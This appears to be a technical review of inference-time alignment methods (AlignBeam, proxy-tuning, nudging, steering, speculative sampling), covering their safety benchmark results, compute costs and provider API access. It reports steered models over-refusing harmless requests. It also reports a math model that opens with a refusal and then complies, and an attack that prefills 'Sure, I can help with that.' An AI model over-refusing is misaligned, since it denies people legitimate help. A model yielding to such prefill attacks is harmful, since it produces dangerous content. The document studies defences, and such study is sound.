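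Chawla and colleagues tested AlignBeam on three models fine-tuned for medicine, finance and mathematics, and on two untuned general models. On AdvBench, a set of 520 openly harmful requests, the average share of responses containing a typical refusal phrase rose from 38.1 to 91.5 percent. The share that a separate judge model rated safe rose less, from 66.5 to 97.2 percent, partly because untuned models often write incoherent text that is harmless but not a refusal.

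Mixing just three tokens produced most of the gain. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B with α = 0.85, the AdvBench refusal rate was 17.5 percent without AlignBeam and 30.4 percent when the small model influenced only how the drafts began. The rate rose to 92.7 percent with three mixed tokens and 97.3 percent with 20.

A fixed phrase worked about as well as AlignBeam on harmful requests. Starting Llama's responses with "I cannot comply with that request because" gave a refusal rate of 97.7 percent on AdvBench, compared with 94.4 percent for AlignBeam. The small model's contribution must therefore be in deciding when to refuse. Chawla and colleagues report similar over-refusal for the two methods, but any response with that opening is already a refusal, so their count presumably excludes the opening.

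They also compared AlignBeam with proxy-tuning, which takes the difference in logits between a tuned and an untuned small model and adds it to the large model's logits. Both methods steered Qwen3 8B Base, which has the same vocabulary as the small models. The table shows the share of responses that judge models rated as safe.

| Test | No steering | Proxy-tuning | AlignBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 95.6% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
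| HarmBench, standard | 80.8% | 83.2% | 89.8% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 64.5% | 69.4% | 90.3% |
| Sorry-Bench | 55.2% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 81.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 27.6% | 29.4% | 32.6% |

AlignBeam led on five of the six tests. Its largest lead, on contextual HarmBench, was measured on only 62 prompts. In another experiment, where an aligned 7B model guided Qwen2.5 7B Base, both methods scored 87.1 percent on that test.

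### Disguised requests and late compliance

Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B shows how far AlignBeam remains from full alignment training. These are again shares of responses rated as safe:

| Test | Untuned | Untuned with AlignBeam | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 52.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench, standard | 49.1% | 91.6% | 95.2% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 53.2% | 80.7% | 98.4% |
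| Sorry-Bench | 34.9% | 74.3% | 83.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 21.5% | 30.1% | 62.2% |

AlignBeam nearly matched the instruction-tuned model on AdvBench but scored less than half as high on WildJailbreak, where the requests spread the harm over several sentences. Averaged over all five models, the refusal rate on WildJailbreak rose by only 1.5 points, to 21.0 percent.

Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gain on WildJailbreak to the short prefix, but the small model may be the bigger problem. It can only add refusals that it would produce itself, and a 3B model may not recognize a disguised harmful request. Proxy-tuning, which normally steers every token, gained even less on this benchmark. The instruction-tuned Llama's score on it fell from 62.2 to 52.0 percent when the researchers added AlignBeam.

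The mathematics model, DeepSeek-Math 7B, failed differently. With six mixed tokens, it opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Raising the number to 20 made this rarer but did not eliminate it. An untuned model tends to finish a refusal because refusals in ordinary text usually continue as refusals, but this model's training had taught it to answer whatever it was asked. The other models may also have complied late in some cases, which the results would miss because AlignBeam cuts a draft short soon after it opens with a refusal phrase.

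AlignBeam also made over-refusal worse. On XSTest, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 5.6 to 40.0 percent, but some of the 450 prompts are unsafe, so part of that increase is correct. Refusals of harmless requests, a cleaner measure, rose from 11.0 to 22.3 percent on OR-Bench-Hard and from 10.0 to 26.0 percent on the harmless part of JailbreakBench. It's unclear whether the instruction-tuned Llama does better, because Chawla and colleagues report its refusal rates on these sets only with AlignBeam added.

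### Steering where the model is unsure

Nudging, the method of Fei and colleagues, can act anywhere in a response. The large untuned model generates text until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold, typically 0.3 or 0.4. A small aligned model then supplies one word, and the large model continues. The models exchange text, so they don't need the same vocabulary. The table shows average accuracy on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge.

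| Large and small model | Large, untuned | Small, aligned | Large with nudging | Large, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

On most tests, the small model supplied only about 10 percent of the tokens. Many of these were formatting or phrases such as "let's solve this problem step by step", while the large model generated most of the reasoning.

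The averages slightly overstate how well nudging does, because Llama 2 70B Chat does badly on two puzzle tests, one about coin flips and one about joining the last letters of words. Without them, the chat model leads by 61.6 to 60.0. Nudging beat proxy-tuning by 5 to 10 points for all three model families, but more than half of its lead with Gemma came from the last-letter puzzle. Proxy-tuning was slightly better with Gemma on all three sets of mathematics problems.

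Nudging did much worse with Llama 3, whose alignment training also aimed to improve mathematics, coding and reasoning. A few words of guidance could not replace that training in the large model. The untuned 70B model solved 39.7 percent of GSM8K problems, the aligned 8B model 73.3 percent and the aligned 70B model 82.8 percent. Nudging the 70B model with the 8B one gave 68.5 percent, less than the 8B model scored alone.

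Sparse junction steering uses a trained value model instead of a small aligned one. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, multiply each candidate token's probability by exp(V/β), as in the exact rule, but only where the large model's entropy is high. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over possible next tokens. The best threshold was usually around 1.0, a little below the entropy of an even choice among three tokens. For a response of $T$ tokens, the value model's training loss is

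$$\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V(x,y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\right)^2.$$

The loss only requires the average of the scores to match the reward, so different tokens can get different scores, and a token's score may differ from the true prefix value.

Steering worked best when applied to 20 to 80 percent of tokens, and steering more than that sometimes made responses worse. With 20 to 40 percent of tokens steered, untuned Qwen3 models matched their instruction-tuned versions on most tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Untuned Llama 3 models matched theirs only on harmlessness, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the untuned models' less fluent writing. Steering only the opening tokens was competitive on safety but hurt helpfulness, so the opening seems to matter most for refusals.

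These scores come from a reward model in the same Skywork series as the one used to train the value model, so the two may share errors. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge some of the responses and found the same trends among the steering and search methods.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* describes a third method, which needs only an ordinary reward model. The language model writes a passage, stopping when its entropy passes a threshold. The method then uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which token at the start of the passage would raise the reward most, inserts it, and has the language model write the passage again. After up to eight attempts, it keeps the passage with the highest reward. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would favor tokens that lower the reward, presumably a slip, since the gradient-guided passages scored higher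 than ordinary samples.)

The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is already aligned, using an attack that begins each response with "Sure, I can help with that." The rate of harmful responses fell from 54.0 to 26.2 percent, while best-of-64 lowered it to 34.3 percent. Inserted tokens made up about 9.7 percent of the text. In a related test, selecting among passages without gradients lowered the rate to 38.0 percent, so the gradient probably accounts for less than half of the improvement. On a 3B model with a weaker reward model, the rate fell only from 67.8 to 59.4 percent.

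### Is alignment shallow?

These results fit better with the view that only the shallow part of alignment is easy to add than with the view that alignment as a whole is shallow and therefore easy to add. A change at one position can also depend on a great deal of knowledge. Choosing between "I cannot" and "Sure" affects only the first few tokens, but choosing correctly requires understanding the request.

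Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial knowledge from the rest. They trained only the last layer of untuned Llama 2 models, which converts hidden states into logits, to imitate the chat versions. This eliminated harmful answers on AdvBench, as full alignment training did, but produced only 58 percent of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78 percent of their gain in truthfulness. In one example, the modified model copied the chat model's step-by-step layout but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

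How shallow alignment looks also depends on the performance required. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure what a model still lacks for a task by the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score $\delta$ with access to the model's weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

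Nobody can compute the exact size of the smallest program that works, but any working program gives an upper limit. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Models with only pretraining typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best results, whereas models with later training needed far less. Later training therefore made abilities much easier to use, even if those abilities came from pretraining.

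Safety training may also affect a model more than its responses suggest. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that aligned models' hidden states still contain a signal of harm well into a harmful response. The signal becomes clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model that continues a harmful answer may therefore be failing to use information it already has.

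Training can also extend the effect further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with preference training in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe responses, staged training suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO. It also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply a harmful opening. AlignBeam's mixing normally ends after six tokens, so it can affect later tokens only through the words already written.

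## What steering and adapters cost in use, and what access they need

Most decoding-time methods add computation at every token, though steering only the opening tokens of a response adds little. Training requires computation only once, so which approach uses less in total depends on how much text the model will write. The choice also depends on access, because a provider's interface may allow only a few of the methods.

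### When training becomes cheaper

A merged adapter adds nothing per token, while a proxy pair adds two small models and best-of-N multiplies generation by N.

Suppose a developer trains an 8B model with GRPO on 320,000 responses of 500 tokens each, or 160 million tokens. For every parameter and token, generation takes about 2 operations, the reference model and the reward model take 2 each, and the update takes 6. That makes 12 if all the models are the same size, so the run takes

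$$12 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (1.6 \times 10^8) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. Training a 1B model in the same way, for use in a proxy pair, takes about $1.9 \times 10^{18}$. The pair then adds $4 \times 10^9$ operations per generated token to the $16 \times 10^9$ that the 8B model needs. Full training becomes cheaper after

$$\frac{1.54 \times 10^{19} - 0.19 \times 10^{19}}{4 \times 10^9} \approx 3.4 \times 10^9$$

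tokens. LoRA saves a third of the update, which lowers the 12 operations to 10 and the break-even point to about 2.7 billion tokens.

For full training, the break-even point depends only on the number of training tokens $T$ and the ratio between the large model's size $P$ and the size $p$ of each small one:

$$3T\left(\frac{P}{p} - 1\right).$$

A 70B model with a 7B pair would break even at 4.3 billion tokens, not much later than the 8B model. A service that writes 100,000 responses of 500 tokens a day reaches 3.4 billion tokens in 67 days. At 1,000 responses a day, that would take 18 years, so steering saves money mainly for models with few users.

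Best-of-N reaches the break-even point much sooner. With N = 16 and an 8B reward model, each returned response requires generating 15 extra responses and scoring all 16, which takes about $5 \times 10^{11}$ operations per returned token. Both methods need the reward model, and best-of-16 needs no other training, but full RL still uses less total compute after about 31 million tokens, or 62,000 responses.

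These figures assume that the methods work equally well, although a small pair often delivers only part of the benefit of full training. They also count only one training run. If developing the recipe takes ten times as much compute as the final run, for both the large model and the small one, the break-even point for the pair rises to 34 billion tokens. But slower generation lowers the break-even point, because an operation usually takes longer in generation than in a training update, as the chip spends much of its time waiting for weights from memory.

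### Measured running times

Measured delays are larger than the operation counts suggest. Liu and colleagues timed proxy-tuning with a pair of 7B models on outputs of 512 tokens. Llama 2 13B took 41.6 seconds with the pair, about 2.5 times as long as the directly tuned 13B model, which took 16.4 seconds. At 70B, the times were 88.2 and 55.7 seconds, a ratio of about 1.6. Based on parameter count alone, the ratios should have been about 2.1 and 1.2.

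The three models ran one after another in these tests. When Liu and colleagues ran them at the same time on three GPUs, proxy-tuning took about as long as the directly tuned model did on one, though it still required the extra computation.

Steering only some tokens would reduce both. Proxy-tuning changed the large model's top choice at only 13.5 percent of positions on word problems and 17.3 percent on general instructions, mostly early in the response. But steering only the first few tokens didn't work well, because the untuned model then tended to repeat itself endlessly.

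AlignBeam mixes in a small aligned model for the first few tokens. With three drafts, it took about 5 times as long as plain generation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the time per response rose from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds, of which finishing the drafts took 69 percent and mixing took 30 percent. With one draft, AlignBeam took about twice as long as plain generation and, according to Chawla and colleagues, kept about 80 percent of the safety gain.

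They also report a factor of about 5 for proxy-tuning, but they ran it with three drafts as well, so the figure doesn't contradict the lower ones above. Even generating with a fixed refusal opening, which needs no second model, took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as plain generation in their tests. Some of the measured delay therefore probably comes from the test software or from differences in response length.

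For best-of-N, the delay can grow much more slowly than N, because samples generated in parallel share each read of the weights from memory. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) selected among candidates at each step of a mathematical solution. With a 7B model on an H100 GPU, a step took 0.57 seconds with 4 candidates and 0.94 seconds with 16, which is 1.65 times as long for four times as many candidates.

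### Letting a small model write the draft

Speculative sampling uses the same property of the hardware to speed up a single response. A small draft model writes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes about as long as generating one token. It accepts each drafted token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\pi_{\text{large}}}{\pi_{\text{draft}}}\right).$$

At the first rejection, speculative decoding draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gives a lower probability than the large model does, in proportion to $\pi_{\text{large}} - \pi_{\text{draft}}$. Suppose the draft model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The method accepts a proposed A half the time, so A appears with probability 0.3. It always accepts a proposed B and replaces every rejected A with B, so B appears with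 probability 0.7. The output has exactly the large model's distribution, so the method saves time without changing how aligned the output is.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, made it a steering method by aligning the draft model with DPO. Under the standard rule, the large model would reject most of what an aligned draft model proposes. In one pair of models, alignment lowered the acceptance rate from 33 to 8 percent. They therefore compare the large model with the draft model as it was before alignment, and accept with probability

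$$\min\left(1, \frac{\pi_{\text{large}}}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}}\right).$$

After a rejection, the replacement comes from a distribution proportional to the positive part of $\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\pi_{\text{large}}/\pi_{\text{untuned}} - 1)$. The intended result is proxy-tuning's product, $\pi_{\text{large}}\pi_{\text{tuned}}/\pi_{\text{untuned}}$.

Li and colleagues' proof that this recovers RLHF's exact solution assumes that the products add up to one, which they generally don't. Suppose the draft model gives tokens A and B equal probabilities before alignment and 0.8 and 0.2 after it, while the large model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The product is 0.32 for both tokens, so after normalization each should appear half the time. Under the new rule, the large model accepts A 40 percent of the times the draft model proposes it and otherwise replaces it with B, so A appears only 32 percent of the time.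 The method therefore steers less strongly here than proxy-tuning would.

The table shows the average score from a separate reward model and the time in seconds to generate a response of up to 128 tokens. Best-of-N used 10 samples for Llama and 5 for the two models from OPT, an older Meta family.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, reward | Time | OPT 6.7B, reward | Time | OPT 13B, reward | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
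| Plain generation | 5.63 | 6.5 | 3.21 | 5.5 | 3.13 | 9.5 |
| Best-of-N | 6.37 | 58.0 | 3.28 | 22.7 | 3.49 | 69.4 |
| Standard speculative sampling | 5.74 | 7.6 | 2.00 | 3.1 | 3.85 | 14.9 |
| Reward-shifted version | 6.14 | 10.7 | 3.88 | 7.8 | 4.06 | 13.6 |

The reward-shifted version was 3 to 5 times as fast as best-of-N, though slower than plain generation. On Llama, the newest of the three models, it scored lower than best-of-N. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Li and colleagues limited best-of-N's reward model to the size of the draft model, which had at most 0.5B parameters.

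The OPT scores are hard to trust. Standard speculative sampling leaves the distribution unchanged, so it should get the same average reward as plain generation, but it scored 1.2 points lower on one OPT model and 0.7 points higher on the other. These differences are as large as the reward-shifted version's gains, and the results come from a single run.

Guided speculative inference, the method of Geuter and colleagues, speeds up selection instead. Applying standard speculative sampling to every candidate in best-of-N works poorly, because a large batch already keeps the chip busy and checking wrong drafts is no longer nearly free. Their method drafts whole reasoning steps:

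1. The small model writes N candidates for the next step.
2. A reward model scores each one, and the large model computes its probability in a single pass.
3. The method adds a correction to each reward, $\tilde r = r + \beta\log(\pi_{\text{large}}/\pi_{\text{small}})$, and picks a candidate with probability proportional to $\exp(\tilde r/\beta)$.
4. If the chosen candidate's corrected reward is below a threshold, the large model writes N candidates itself and the method picks among those by reward.

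The correction compensates for drawing candidates from the small model instead of the large one. Multiplying $\pi_{\text{small}}$ by $\exp(\tilde r/\beta)$ gives $\pi_{\text{large}}\exp(r/\beta)$, which, once normalized, is RLHF's solution for the large model. A theorem shows that the distribution of the chosen candidate approaches this solution as the number of candidates grows, but this is no guarantee in practice. At the β used in the experiments, coming within one nat of the target would require more than $10^{17}$ candidates per step, and the researchers used at most 256.

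The method still worked fairly well on mathematics and science questions. With a 1.7B model drafting for a 14B one, the small model's step passed the threshold about 90 percent of the time. With 16 candidates, a step took 1.21 seconds instead of 1.82, and accuracy was about 3 percent lower in relative terms. Total time per problem fell by up to 28 percent. These results may not carry over to preferences about tone or safety, because few reward models can score those reliably one step at a time.

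### Many adapters on one model

Merging ties the whole model to one adapter. A provider with many customers can instead keep one copy of the base model in memory and leave the adapters separate. For a request $x_i$ from customer $i$, each adapted layer computes

$$Wx_i + \frac{\alpha}{r}B_iA_ix_i.$$

The server applies the shared base weights to all customers' requests in one batch and adds each request's adapter term separately. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter adds only 1.6 percent to the arithmetic. The percentage increase in delay is probably somewhat larger, because chips handle many small multiplications less efficiently than one big one.

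The memory saving is much larger. One hundred fully fine-tuned versions of an 8B model take 1.6 TB. One base model takes 16 GB and a rank-32 adapter takes less than 0.2 GB, so a hundred adapters and the base model fit into about 36 GB. Steering can share a base model in the same way, but each customer needs a separate small model that runs at every token.

### Training the steering into the weights

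A developer who has the weights can also train the model to imitate its steered outputs. The simplest way is to run best-of-N on a set of prompts and fine-tune the model on the best response to each. If training succeeds perfectly, a single response from the new model is as good as the best of N from the old one, though in practice it will be somewhat worse.

With the numbers used above, best-of-16 on 20,000 prompts generates 160 million tokens and keeps 10 million. Generation, scoring and one pass of fine-tuning take about $5.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, a little over a third of the RL run. This uses less compute than running best-of-16 for every user once the model has served about 11 million tokens. A developer can repeat the process from the improved model, which may write good responses that the original almost never produced. After several rounds, the procedure closely resembles RL.

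For a proxy pair, the model can learn to match the steered probabilities at every token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. If 10 million tokens are enough, training takes about $6.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, including generation by the steered model. Dropping the steering then saves that much compute after about 170 million generated tokens, compared with 3.4 billion for RL from scratch.

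Training makes the behavior part of the model, but the developer can no longer turn down the steering strength when the reward model proves wrong. Chawla and colleagues describe the safety that AlignBeam provides as "loaned", and steering kept outside the weights protects only where the operator runs it.

### What each method needs from the large model

The list runs from the most access to the least, and each level also allows the methods below it.

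| Access | Methods |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Full fine-tuning, LoRA |
| Hidden states | Steering vectors, ReFT, Proxy-RLHF |
| Logits for the whole vocabulary | Proxy-tuning, GenARM, reward-shifted speculative sampling |
| A few log-probabilities per token | ARGS, nudging, proxy-tuning on multiple-choice questions |
| Text only | Best-of-N |

Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because the two differ by a constant that rescaling removes. But providers return log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, if at all. Most token-level methods also need the model to continue a partly written response, which some interfaces don't allow.

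Liu and colleagues ran into both limits with GPT-3.5. The interface returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens and always started a new turn, so they could not steer anything longer than one token. They therefore used multiple-choice questions about recent news and adjusted only the probabilities of the letters A to D. They left out the 1.8 percent of questions for which none of the four letters was in the top five. The gain of 2.3 points described earlier shows that a pair of small models can improve a closed model's choice among four letters, but it is little evidence about steering whole responses.

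Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, tried to make better use of similar access. An earlier method, Consistent Proxy Tuning, includes the large model's logits in the small model's training loss, so that the small model learns what the two models combined still get wrong. But this requires querying the large model for every training example. Xie and colleagues query it for only about 1 percent of the examples, chosen to differ from one another, and fit a Gaussian process to the resulting logits. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts new values from similar known ones and estimates its own uncertainty. Its predictions replace the large model's logits during training, but when the uncertainty is high, the method queries the large model instead.

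On 11 classification and question-answering tests, Llama 2 13B averaged 55.9 percent untuned, 84.9 percent with proxy-tuning, 86.4 percent with Consistent Proxy Tuning, 86.9 percent with the new method and 88.6 percent with full fine-tuning. The 7B model used as the proxy reached 85.3 percent when fully fine-tuned on its own, so adding the large model to it gained less than two points with the new method. The new method used only 1.38 percent as many training queries as Consistent Proxy Tuning, but in use every question still needs a call to the large model.

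Xie and colleagues also tested a commercial interface, Qwen-Plus, which returned five log-probabilities. The task was to decide whether one statement follows from another. With only 31 training queries, accuracy rose from 90.9 to 93.5 percent. The tuned 14B proxy alone scored 92.4 percent, which is just three fewer correct answers out of 275 than the proxy and Qwen-Plus combined.

### What providers offer in late 2026

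Access to log-probabilities has become less dependable. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A year later, newer models lacked them. J_Kvt asked about this on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, and was told that Gemini 3 models no longer return them, by design. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that log-probabilities worked with preview versions of these models until requests suddenly began to fail. A product built on token-level steering could stop working in the same way.

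OpenAI's interface is less consistent. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on its developer forum, users tested several models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 all returned the log-probability of the chosen token. Steering also needs the log-probabilities of alternative tokens. Requests for two or more alternatives worked with GPT-5.1 but caused server errors with GPT-5.2 and 5.4. A later request to GPT-5.4 for 20 alternatives succeeded, while the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed. The original GPT-5 rejected such requests altogether, with a message that reasoning models don't support them.

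Fine-tuning through OpenAI is also ending. Under OpenAI's schedule, organizations that had never used the service lost access in May 2026, and other customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027. Tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 happens on January 14, 2027. A customer who tuned GPT-4.1 on the last possible day could use the model for about a week, unless OpenAI agreed to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

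Customers can still pay for training on models with open weights. Tinker, a tuning service from Thinking Machines, offers LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, with a default rank of 32. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommends a learning rate 20 to 100 times as high as for full fine-tuning. The company's own published sweep gave a factor of about 10, so customers would benefit from testing several rates.
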